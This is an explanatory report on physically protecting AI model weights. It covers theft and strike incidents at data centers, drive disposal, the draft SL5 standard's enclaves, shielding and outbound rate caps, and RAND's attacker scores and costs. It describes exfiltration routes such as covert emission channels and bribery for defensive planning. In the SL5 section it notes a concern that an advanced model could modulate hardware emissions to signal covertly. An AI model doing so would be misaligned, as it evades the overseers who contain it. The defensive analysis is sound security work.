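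The robbery required violence and a saw but no computer skills, and it would have been within the budget of RAND's weakest attackers. It matters to AI developers because these servers were in use, so their drives would normally have held customers' data. In a similar robbery, an AI company would certainly lose equipment, but its weights would be exposed only if the thieves could read the drives. An alarm on the walls and guards who could arrive within minutes would probably have stopped this robbery early.

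### Soldiers in Myanmar's data centers

Myanmar's military raided data centers in Yangon and other cities before dawn on February 1, 2021, as it seized power. The Japan Times (2021), citing an eyewitness and a person briefed on the events, reports that soldiers ordered telecom technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet. The soldiers also cut wires without knowing what they were for. Most of the country's internet users lost their connections. OONI's *Myanmar*, an analysis of the outages, describes a complete shutdown that began on February 6 and lasted nearly 30 hours, followed by nightly shutdowns from February 15.

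The soldiers wanted to stop a service. Cutting random wires would be a poor way to steal a model, so a government that wanted weights could instead send specialists and order the staff to keep the machines running. Private guards can't hold off an army, and nobody should expect technicians to try.

The useful decisions therefore come much earlier. A developer can keep its weights out of countries whose governments might seize them. If it runs a model there anyway, it can leave the keys abroad with people whom local soldiers can't threaten. Those people also need a way to shut the servers down remotely, because a running server already has the keys.

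### Cargo theft

AI hardware is easier to steal before it reaches a guarded building. Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, estimates that cargo theft in the United States and Canada caused losses of $725 million in 2025 (*Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025*, 2026). Articles on AI hardware theft often cite this figure, but it covers every kind of cargo, including 708 thefts of food and drink. Verisk lists business computing hardware among the top targets but gives no separate total for it.

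Cargo theft incidents fell by 26 percent between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, according to Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026). Verisk warns that a few extreme losses heavily influenced the average value per theft.

Industry leaders and investigators who spoke to NBC News gave a narrower estimate of more than $100 million in AI data-center equipment lost in transit since June 2026, according to *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026). NBC itself identified about two dozen such thefts in the US since 2025. Overhaul, a firm that helps companies protect shipments, has counted more than $150 million in AI equipment losses since it began tracking them, according to *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just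 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026). The two totals may include some of the same thefts, so adding them could double-count losses.

These sums are small for the industry. Amazon alone committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), and $100 million is less than 0.05% of that. But a single theft can badly delay a project, and Verisk told Fortune that the disruption can cost several times more than the stolen technology (Rogelberg, 2026, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*).

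Some of the thieves are violent and well organized. Wilkins describes how a trailer bound for a data center in Georgia disappeared after another driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting it. The trailer turned up days later without its $13 million of equipment. A $10 million server rack on its way to Texas vanished after a similar collision, and someone had interfered with its GPS tracker. Other gangs take over a shipping company's email account and redirect the load. Shippers can counter this by confirming any change of driver or destination through a separate, known contact.

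The thieves seem to want hardware they can resell, often in countries that US export rules prevent from buying it. In September 2026, someone stole two trailers, one with Nvidia branding, from the self-driving truck company PlusAI in California. Each contained about 20,000 pounds of sand, which PlusAI uses as a test load. The thieves broke the trailers open and abandoned them.

New equipment contains no weights, so these thefts caused financial losses and delays but didn't expose secrets. If a stolen shipment is recovered, the original buyer should check it for tampering before installing anything. Used equipment leaving a data center is a bigger concern because it may still hold weights. Failed drives go back to manufacturers, retired servers go to resellers, and companies move racks between sites. Verisk expected thieves to keep targeting storage drives in 2026. Someone who steals used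 drives for their resale value could unknowingly obtain a model's weights, and so could whoever buys the drives.

### Strikes on Gulf data centers

In early March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) confirmed damage to three facilities in the Gulf. Drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near one in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, according to Haranas.

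AWS divides each region into zones with separate data centers so that one can take over if another fails. A second zone in Bahrain went down in April, taking the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

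In July, Iranian state media announced that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, but the claim is unconfirmed. Morales (2026), in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, notes that Amazon had moved its operations out in early April.

No public report places a frontier model's weights in the damaged buildings, though headlines such as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) might suggest that the strikes hit frontier models. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it.

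An attacker can use a missile to destroy a copy of the weights, but not to steal it. For a developer, the main danger is losing the only checkpoint of an expensive training run. Keeping copies far enough away prevents that. Chan reports that the zones in an AWS region are all within 100 kilometers of each other, close enough for one war to reach several. Each extra copy also has to be guarded, so a few encrypted backups in distant places make more sense than many.

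A strike can also expose weights indirectly. Firefighters, engineers and salvage crews may have to enter while the locks and cameras have no power, and some drives will have survived. The owner should account for every drive and treat any missing one as stolen.

### What a thief can read afterward

A stolen server holds much less data than it did while it was running, because accelerator and host memory normally lose their contents soon after the power goes off. Very cold memory chips retain data for longer, and drives keep their contents for years.

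How much of a model is on a stolen server's drives depends on what the server was used for. If a training run spread its checkpoint evenly across 1,000 servers without duplicates, 20 stolen servers would hold 2 percent of it. A server that answers customers' questions may be a greater loss, because it may keep the whole model on its own drive so it can restart quickly.

Encrypting stored data (encryption at rest) protects either kind of drive if someone removes it from the server. But some servers store the key themselves and unlock their drives at startup, which gives weaker protection if the whole server is stolen. A safer design makes the server request the key over the cluster's internal network each time it starts. A stolen server can't reach that network, and staff can also block it from getting the key.

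### Discarded drives

Drives that nobody encrypted or properly erased are the main exception, and a thief may be able to get them without breaking in. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million. The regulator found that the firm had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold them, and some reached an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. Morgan Stanley never recovered most of the devices. In a separate equipment replacement, it lost track of 42 servers that could encrypt data but had run for years with encryption switched off.

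The same mistakes could expose model weights. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is on the drive. Overwriting the whole drive is better, but ordinary software can't reach every part of a solid-state drive, and a broken drive may not respond to commands. If the owner encrypted the drive from the start, destroying every copy of the key makes the data unreadable even on a broken drive.

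Destroying drives in front of witnesses protects the weights if the encryption was done wrong. Two people check a drive's serial number against the inventory, watch a machine shred the drive and sign a record. Shredding on site avoids trucking readable drives elsewhere, and the serial number check reveals missing drives. Manufacturers often want failed drives back under warranty, so the developer needs a contract that lets it keep them, even if it has to buy the replacements, which cost very little compared with a frontier model.

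### Which controls protect the weights

| Control | Effect on weight theft | Effect on the running of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, walls and guards | Keep intruders away from running machines | Deter robbery and sabotage, but not missiles |
| Fast response to alarms | Limits intruders' time with the machines | Limits theft and damage |
| Encryption at rest | Makes stolen drives unreadable | Almost none |
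| Keys stored elsewhere | Protects the data when a whole server is stolen | Servers can't restart if they can't reach the keys |
| Witnessed destruction of drives | Keeps old drives from leaking weights | None |
| Distant backups | Add copies that need protection | Let work resume elsewhere |

Encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys elsewhere is the best-value way to protect them. It would work against a robbery like the one in Chicago, the theft of a truckload of used drives, and the loss of drives after a fire. It does not help the owner keep working after a theft, because the stolen accelerators are still gone.

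Running machines still need guards and walls, which work if

time to detect + time to respond < time the barriers hold

All three times are measured in minutes. The first runs from the start of the break-in to the alarm, the second from the alarm to the arrival of people able to stop the intruders, and the third from the start of the break-in until the intruders reach the machines. A thicker wall helps little if the alarm sounds only after someone has got through it. An operator can test the first two times with drills, which would show whether its guards could arrive in time.

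Intruders may also threaten an employee, as they did in Chicago and Myanmar. If the company publicizes that nobody on site can unlock the weights alone, staff can safely obey an armed robber, and the robber has less reason to hurt them.

Physical defenses offer little protection against military attack. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) quotes Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, as saying that data centers can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb. The same article reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practice switching to another site. A developer can rehearse this with its own training runs by restoring a checkpoint at a second site and confirming that the run resumes. The rehearsal should include the key system, because an encrypted backup is useless if the strike destroyed the only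 copy of its key.

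## The building and network rules of the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard combines shielding, alarms, isolated networks and limits on outgoing data into a design for whole facilities. Version 0.1, by Thiergart and colleagues, is dated March 2026 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May.

The draft SL5 standard was written for the SL5 Task Force, with help from about 100 technical specialists from AI labs, government and data center companies. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The people thanked do not necessarily endorse every rule.

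The draft assumes RAND's strongest attacker, OC5, whose operations are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and ordering chips with new security features. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay, or set of additions, to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls.

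The draft is mainly intended for labs whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a lab would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the draft bars public access to anything on the protected network. A developer that wants to offer the model to customers online needs another copy elsewhere, with weaker protection. RAND thought in 2024 that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against the most capable states. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep running models for users at all under SL5. The design therefore suits an unreleased model much better than one already in public use.

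### An enclave inside an isolated network

The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, with encrypted links between them. City offices matter because, as Thiergart said in her talk, leading engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data center.

The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain the machines that need direct access to protected models to train, run, adjust or study them. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and nobody can write and run code interactively. Other experiments, including those that AI models design and carry out, run elsewhere on the SL5 Network in confined environments. A malicious or faulty experiment there would have to break into an enclave to read any weights.

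This separation will slow some research. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, give the user full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rewrite such tools and submit each new version for approval.

All equipment on the SL5 Network, and every desk from which someone can access the network, must be in a Red Zone. The construction rules for Red Zones come from those for a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building constructed to US intelligence standards for handling highly classified information. A Black Zone is an area with no network path to the protected information. Both zones can be in the same building, so a company doesn't have to apply the Red Zone rules to its reception and ordinary offices.

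### Walls, doors and alarms

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, including where ducts and power lines pass through. The draft standard forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and those windows must be shielded and impossible to open. Fences and controlled areas outside the zone can help guards notice an intruder earlier.

The barrier must also block sound so that people outside can't overhear conversations. This protects research secrets more than weights, so a data hall where nobody discusses research needs soundproofing less than an office does. Thiergart and colleagues say the choice of SCIF rules should depend on whether a lab wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, models acting on their own and the theft of research ideas.

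Every entrance and exit needs a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. Sensors check that nobody has followed an authorized person in, and each person has to identify themselves in more than one way. This would make a borrowed badge, like the one Linwei Ding's colleague used for him, much less useful, especially if one of the checks is a fingerprint. A guard who can override the doors could still let in accomplices, as a supervisor did at Sumitomo Mitsui.

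Sensors must cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Someone has to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers while the room is empty. These categories suit offices that lock papers in safes, but a running server can't go in one, so five minutes looks like the right target for a data hall. A remote site would probably need to keep its response team on the premises to meet that target.

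### Wireless devices and cables

The draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones and requires staff to remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment they install. This prevents accidental wireless links and keeps out phones and smartwatches that could receive data over a covert channel. It would also defeat the hidden Wi-Fi circuit that Barbaza and colleagues tested. However, the ban won't keep out a phone in someone's pocket unless guards search for it.

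The ban extends to cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment. Read literally, it could also exclude the cameras that record who opens a rack, so a developer would have to decide whether to exempt wired security cameras. Researchers would have to work all day without a phone or video calls.

Cables that carry traffic from a Weight Enclave out of a Red Zone need a protected distribution system: hardened conduits and alarms that make the cable difficult to tap unnoticed. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. Someone who records encrypted data might later steal the key or find a flaw in the encryption. Protected conduits are practical between neighboring buildings. Over long distances, the draft relies on the pair of encryption devices from different manufacturers described earlier.

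### Shielding rooms and racks

Red Zones need metal shielding against radio leaks and power conditioning so that nobody can learn anything from the power line. On top of that, racks that process protected models in a Weight Enclave need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Decibels convert to an ordinary ratio as follows:

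reduction in power = 10^(decibels / 10)

Shielding of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the shielding has roughly the same effect as moving the receiver 100,000 times farther away. By this rule, the TrojPix signal, which reached 208 meters outdoors, would carry about 2 millimeters beyond a fully shielded rack. The rule is less accurate so close to the source, so this figure is only a rough guide to how strict the requirement is.

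The second layer of shielding protects the weights if the first has a gap, and stops one rack's emissions from reaching other equipment in the same room. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI model could vary a machine's emissions to send messages. MagWhisper showed that a program can signal through a GPU, but none of the published experiments described earlier involved a model doing so on its own initiative.

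Rack shielding stops working whenever someone opens the rack door. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the NIST draft mentioned at the start, describes hardware failures as daily and sometimes hourly. The room's shielding and the ban on wireless devices therefore have to provide enough protection on their own during repairs. The specified frequency range also starts at 1 kilohertz, so it may not cover the lowest-frequency magnetic signals, such as those that *ODINI* sent through a Faraday cage.

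Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. At 60 decibels, the TrojPix signal would carry about 20 centimeters by the same rule, which should be acceptable in a shielded room where nobody can leave a receiver. Published attacks give little reason to pay for more on thousands of racks if the most important keys are in a few well-shielded devices. But a state may have better methods than the published ones, and designing shielded racks into a building is much cheaper than adding them later.

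### The outbound rate cap

The outbound rate cap is the network rule that most directly affects weight theft. Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave would enforce it, regardless of what the software inside tries to send. Unlike monitoring, the cap slows a theft even if nobody detects it. It also applies only to traffic crossing the boundary, which is much smaller than the internal traffic that the Foundation for American Innovation considers so hard to monitor.

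RAND includes a similar measure in SL4 and suggests enforcing it with cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. The limit has to apply to all connections combined, because ten cables at the maximum rate carry ten times as much as one.

The draft sets no figure for the cap and leaves developers to calculate one from the size of the model and the attacker they expect. Rearranging the earlier formula for transfer time gives the cap:

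cap in bits per second = effective size in bits / time in seconds

The effective size is the smallest amount of data useful to a thief, and the time is how long the weights need to stay safe. A terabyte would take about 93 days to leave the enclave at 1 megabit per second, and about 2.5 years at 100 kilobits per second.

RAND advises assuming an effective size of at most a tenth of the real one. The 100-gigabyte column below shows how much this shortens these times. The last column shows how much ordinary text fits within each cap, assuming four bytes per token.

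| Cap | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes | Text that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | About 30,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 93 days | About 3,000 tokens per second |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years | About 400 tokens per second |
| 2.5 kilobits per second | 100 years | 10 years | About 80 tokens per second |

The two lowest rates correspond to RAND's examples for a terabyte model. At SL4, RAND suggests letting out no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year across all connections. At SL3, it suggests less than 1 percent per year, but only for servers on which researchers run their own code. A cap of 1 megabit per second would let a thief take a usable compressed copy in little more than a week. For a terabyte model, 100 kilobits per second seems closer to a reasonable upper limit, and even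 that depends on someone noticing a steady leak within three months.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave the enclave. If they aren't, Thiergart and colleagues say, the developer needs other controls. If each AI agent writes 50 tokens per second, a cap of 100 kilobits per second would let about 60 agents send out everything they write, but a lab with automated research might run thousands.

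The draft suggests several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The developer can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send only summaries of results. A protected model could also send out a brief plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave could write the code. These methods seem workable for research, but none would let an enclave serve millions of customers.

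The assumption could also fail if models get smaller. RAND warns that caps may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous to release. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out a 10-gigabyte model in less than a day.

A cap on network transfers can't protect small secrets such as keys, because any cap high enough to be useful would let them through. It also doesn't apply to drives, and the draft requires people to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. A thief who can't send the weights over the network has more reason to target those drives or the people who handle them. The developer therefore needs to apply the two-person rule to every such transfer and send the key separately from the drive.

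### Training across several sites

The cap would heavily burden a developer that trains one model at several sites. The draft requires each Weight Enclave to be in a single facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves at different facilities. Companies are moving toward training across several sites because a single site may not have enough space, power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together in near real time.

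Carrying a one-terabyte drive between sites every day moves an average of about 93 million bits per second, nearly a hundred times as much as a 1-megabit-per-second link. But the delay is a problem because accelerators training a model together normally exchange results constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which sites train separately through trial and error and combine their updates once a day by drive. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

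They also ask whether anyone could secure a fast long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If so, the ban on links between enclaves might be unnecessary. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept or alter traffic on such links, but don't propose a ban. Until someone settles the question, a developer that wants SL5 protection should plan for a single site large enough to train the whole model.

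### The dispute among RAND's experts

RAND reports a "heated debate" over rate caps among the experts it interviewed in 2024. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought a lab could adopt them without significantly limiting legitimate work. Others thought caps were ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND doesn't say how many took each side.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from picturing different systems. A cap of a few hundred tokens per second would shut down a public chatbot, but it might hardly affect an enclave that trains a model and sends out only progress reports. The draft avoids the hardest case by keeping customers off the SL5 Network. The claim that caps are ineffective is harder to accept for a large model, because the transfer time is the size of the weights divided by the capped rate. The claim is more persuasive if it means that attackers would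 use a connection the cap doesn't cover, or carry the weights out on a drive.

The nearest thing to practical evidence is Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks like a theft in progress. Anthropic said that the limits alone did not yet make an undetected theft very difficult. It also said that introducing the controls had forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. The announcement doesn't include the rates or how much the controls slowed anyone's work. The controls were part of protections aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so they aren't evidence that a cap would stop an OC5 operation.

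### Who checks the building

Thiergart and colleagues also want advice on, among other things, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression of different Red Zones. The most important question for outsiders is who decides whether a building meets the standard.

A government official makes that decision for a government SCIF, but under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager would make it. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

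The certificate can be useful inside the company because many of the rules are measurable. An engineer can test how much a rack weakens a signal, time the guards' response to an alarm, or try to send data out of an enclave faster than the cap allows. But the person who signs the certificate works for executives who may be in a hurry to use the building, and outsiders can't tell a careful inspection from a careless one. They would have much more reason to trust a certificate if an independent team repeated the tests and could report a failure to someone outside the company.

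### NIST's draft and the FAI review

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. It divides an AI data center into four areas (computing, storage, management and outside access) and reviews the threats to each. Its broad recommendations include checking every request even if it comes from inside the network, logging how people use models and data, and requiring a person's approval before critical actions such as putting a new model into service.

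The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate initiative. It has no equivalent of the SL5 rules on doors, alarms and guards, so a developer could follow it closely and still have a poorly secured building. However, it covers problems that the SL5 draft mostly leaves out, such as several customers sharing the same accelerators.

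The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published its review in February 2026, a month before the date on the SL5 draft. It examined how widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, would apply to a single company training frontier models in its own data center. FAI found that the standards work well in their intended settings but were not designed for AI training. It also found that data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking emissions outside classified sites. This leaves labs to treat a training cluster as an ordinary data center or invent their own rules.

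FAI recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and documenting what has to change for AI. The SL5 draft uses much the same method, so companies that already use SP 800-53 should find it easier to adopt. The draft is more ambitious, however, and describes buildings that would take years to construct, while FAI suggests steps that a company can take now, such as stricter access controls for checkpoints and separate management networks.

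### What US law requires

None of these documents binds private AI developers. Guo and Tomlinson say organizations outside government may use theirs voluntarily. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that contracts could change this, because earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became requirements for some government contractors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including a theft of weights that leads to death or injury. The law doesn't prescribe shielding, guards, rate caps or any particular security level, so a company could comply by publishing and following a plan far weaker than SL5.

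Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader rule for its policy framework, under which any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. That would be an improvement, because a stolen model could first cause harm months after the theft, when it may be hard to trace.

No federal law appears to set general physical security rules for a private company's weights. Companies that handle classified information must follow government rules for that work, but those rules don't automatically cover the rest of their data centers. Institute for Progress' *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Thiergart has suggested rewarding labs that reach high security levels with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. These incentives might work faster than a mandate, since the draft's rules are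 still too incomplete to put into law.

### What labs have adopted

Lab security staff were involved in the draft, but that doesn't commit their employers to it. MATS, a research training program, says the SL5 team is building prototypes of SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs, but it doesn't name the labs.

Anthropic's public safety roadmap shows one lab's progress. In May 2026, the company was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to Anthropic, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security rules, mostly to measure how much the rules would slow people down. It gave priority to other work over building physical protection to match. It planned to start running models in isolated environments in the near future. It also added the physical security of data centers to a set of improvements due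 by July 2027, as it began to build more of its own. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers, and it doesn't include a figure for the productivity lost with the prototypes, which would help settle the argument among RAND's experts.

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as early as the start of 2027, its models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, including in AI. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for roughly this situation, but it could arrive a year or more before buildings that meet the standard are ready. A lab would then have to begin with the measures that fit into an existing data center. It could separate the machines that hold weights from the rest of its network, allow only approved code on them, and cap what they can send out.

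## How the cost of protection rises with the attacker's capability

A lab that can't move straight to SL5 has to decide which protections to buy first and how much to spend on them. The choice depends largely on who is likely to attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defined the five security levels, lists physical measures for each level and estimates how often each class of attacker would succeed against a company with only basic security. It doesn't price the measures, so the cost figures below come from other sources, and some are only illustrative.

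### RAND's physical measures

Each level in the table also includes everything in the levels above it. The frequencies are RAND's examples.

| Level | Entry and guards | Devices and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An ordinary cloud provider's data center | Nothing extra |
| SL2 | Guards admit only authorized people; the operator restricts and logs visits | Staff report lost or stolen devices |
| SL3 | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every way in; hourly sweeps for intruders | Monthly sweeps for unauthorized devices |
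| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route, so that even two people together can't get in without further approval | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works on the system alone | Weekly inspections for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables; physical removal of wireless parts and ports |

Up to SL2, a company that rents from a standard cloud provider gets most of this protection as part of the service. At SL3 it needs its own guards or a high-end security firm, because the building owner's guards are no longer enough. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the company's hardware, which Nevo and colleagues suspect a standard cloud service can't offer. SL5 adds guards to protect senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material.

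Some improvements cost very little. Keeping camera footage for a year, for example, requires only more storage. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide for AI developers, recommends badges, biometric checks, guards, cameras and keeping access records for 90 days. But the hidden Raspberry Pi at the Indonesian bank was in place for at least four months, so if the bank had kept footage for only 90 days, it would have lost any recording of the person who connected the device.

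### How often RAND expects each attack to work

RAND's experts scored each technique from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker is still far from stealing them.

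The imagined target is an average technology company at SL1. If a technique attacks a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the target had that defense. The table lists all seven of RAND's physical vectors and four related ones, starting with those that score highest at OC3.

| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a malicious portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
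| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation by staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching company devices in other places | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching sensitive systems in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Crossing an air gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Evading locks, cameras and other entry controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
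| Breaking hardware's physical protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seizure of the site by soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A company worried only about criminals and disgruntled employees still needs defenses against planted devices and bribes, because both already score 4 at OC3. Five of the techniques score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and score higher only for states. Stronger locks, shielding and armed guards mainly address those five, so they are poor early purchases for a company that hasn't dealt with bribery.

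The scores assume the most capable attacker in each class, so a typical attacker would do worse. But each score describes a single operation, and Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An attack with a 30 percent chance of working would score 2, and three independent attempts would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success.

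RAND's answer to stronger attackers is more layers of defense. It calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where each layer should hold even if an attacker has beaten all the others. A simplified formula shows why the number grows:

chance of getting through = q^n

Here q is the attacker's chance of beating any one layer, and n is the number of layers. The table uses illustrative values of q, and RAND did not derive its numbers this way.

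| Chance of beating one layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |

A third layer is hardly worth buying against the weakest of these attackers. The strongest attacker still gets through eight layers about once in 17 attempts. Real layers also tend to fail together. At Sumitomo Mitsui, for example, the same supervisor let the intruders in and turned down the cameras.

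### Why the price of an attack misleads

The cost of breaking into a system, which people often use to judge its security, depends on what the attacker already has. Nevo and colleagues give the example of an estimate that a software flaw for taking control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That is a reasonable guide to what a newcomer would have to spend, but a state that already has the flaw can reuse it for much less.

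The same is true of a workshop for altering equipment or a team trained to enter buildings. The average cost of an operation is:

average cost = preparation / number of operations + cost of one more operation

Preparation costs are what an attacker spends on tools, training and access that several operations share. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence service spends $50 million on preparation and then runs 100 operations at $200,000 each. Each operation costs $700,000 on average, but adding another target costs only $200,000. A company may therefore be a target even if nobody would spend $50 million to rob it alone, because the other operations share the preparation costs.

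The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that Stuxnet reportedly cost around a billion dollars, the full budget RAND allows for an OC5 operation. Its makers presumably kept much of the expertise afterward. States can also spread such costs over many operations. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

Reusing a tool is risky because a victim who discovers it may make it useless against other targets. If a tool is worth $5 million in future operations and one more use has a 20 percent chance of exposing it, that risk adds an expected $1 million to the cost of the attack, five times the direct cost in the illustration above. Inspections and good records can therefore deter a state even if they would probably reveal the attack too late to prevent the theft.

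For amateurs, by contrast, cheap equipment makes an attack look easier than it is, because someone still has to get the device to a server in a guarded building.

### What a secure building costs

The closest thing to a market price for an SL5 building is the price of a SCIF, a type of secure room whose construction rules the SL5 draft adapts. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) puts the average cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Ordinary US data centers averaged about $490 to $500 per square foot to build in the first three quarters of 2025, according to the construction-cost service RSMeans. The ranges overlap partly because many SCIFs are offices, which don't need a data center's power and cooling, so subtracting one price from the other wouldn't give the cost of security.

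A better guide to the extra cost is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). It starts with the cost of an ordinary office and adds a percentage for each requirement. The guidance expired in 2014, so its percentages are more useful than its prices. In the table, the first and last rows are the Army's examples, for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF with a baseline of $252 per square foot. The middle rows apply the Army's percentages to the first example.

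| SCIF | Extra construction per sq ft | Security during construction per sq ft | Total extra per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the US, no radio shielding, low or medium threat | $202 | $227 | $429 |
| The same with shielding | $379 | $252 | $631 |
| The same with shielding and a high threat | $379 | $353 | $732 |
| In a friendly foreign country, no shielding, low or medium threat | $252 | $530 | $782 |

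Security during construction includes the people who watch the builders. In the Army's US example, this security costs more than the special construction itself, and abroad it costs more than twice as much as in the US. The higher cost matters to AI companies building overseas because many later inspections could miss a bug hidden in a wall during construction.

The Army's percentages are lower for larger buildings. For a 100,000-square-foot building with shielding and a high threat, they add about $68 million at the 2012 baseline. Doubling that to allow for inflation and the difficulty of shielding a hall full of cooling pipes and power cables gives roughly $140 million. This figure is only a rough illustration and excludes shielded racks and custom chips.

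Even so, the $140 million for secure construction is small compared with the value of the data center. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million, or over 5 percent of its total value. That implies a total value of roughly $10 billion, and $140 million is less than 2 percent of that.

There appears to be no public cost estimate for an SL4 data center. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in an essay for the Institute for Progress that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions" in funding. But that figure is for whole facilities, and a large AI data center costs billions without any special security, so the figure doesn't show how much of the money would go to protection.

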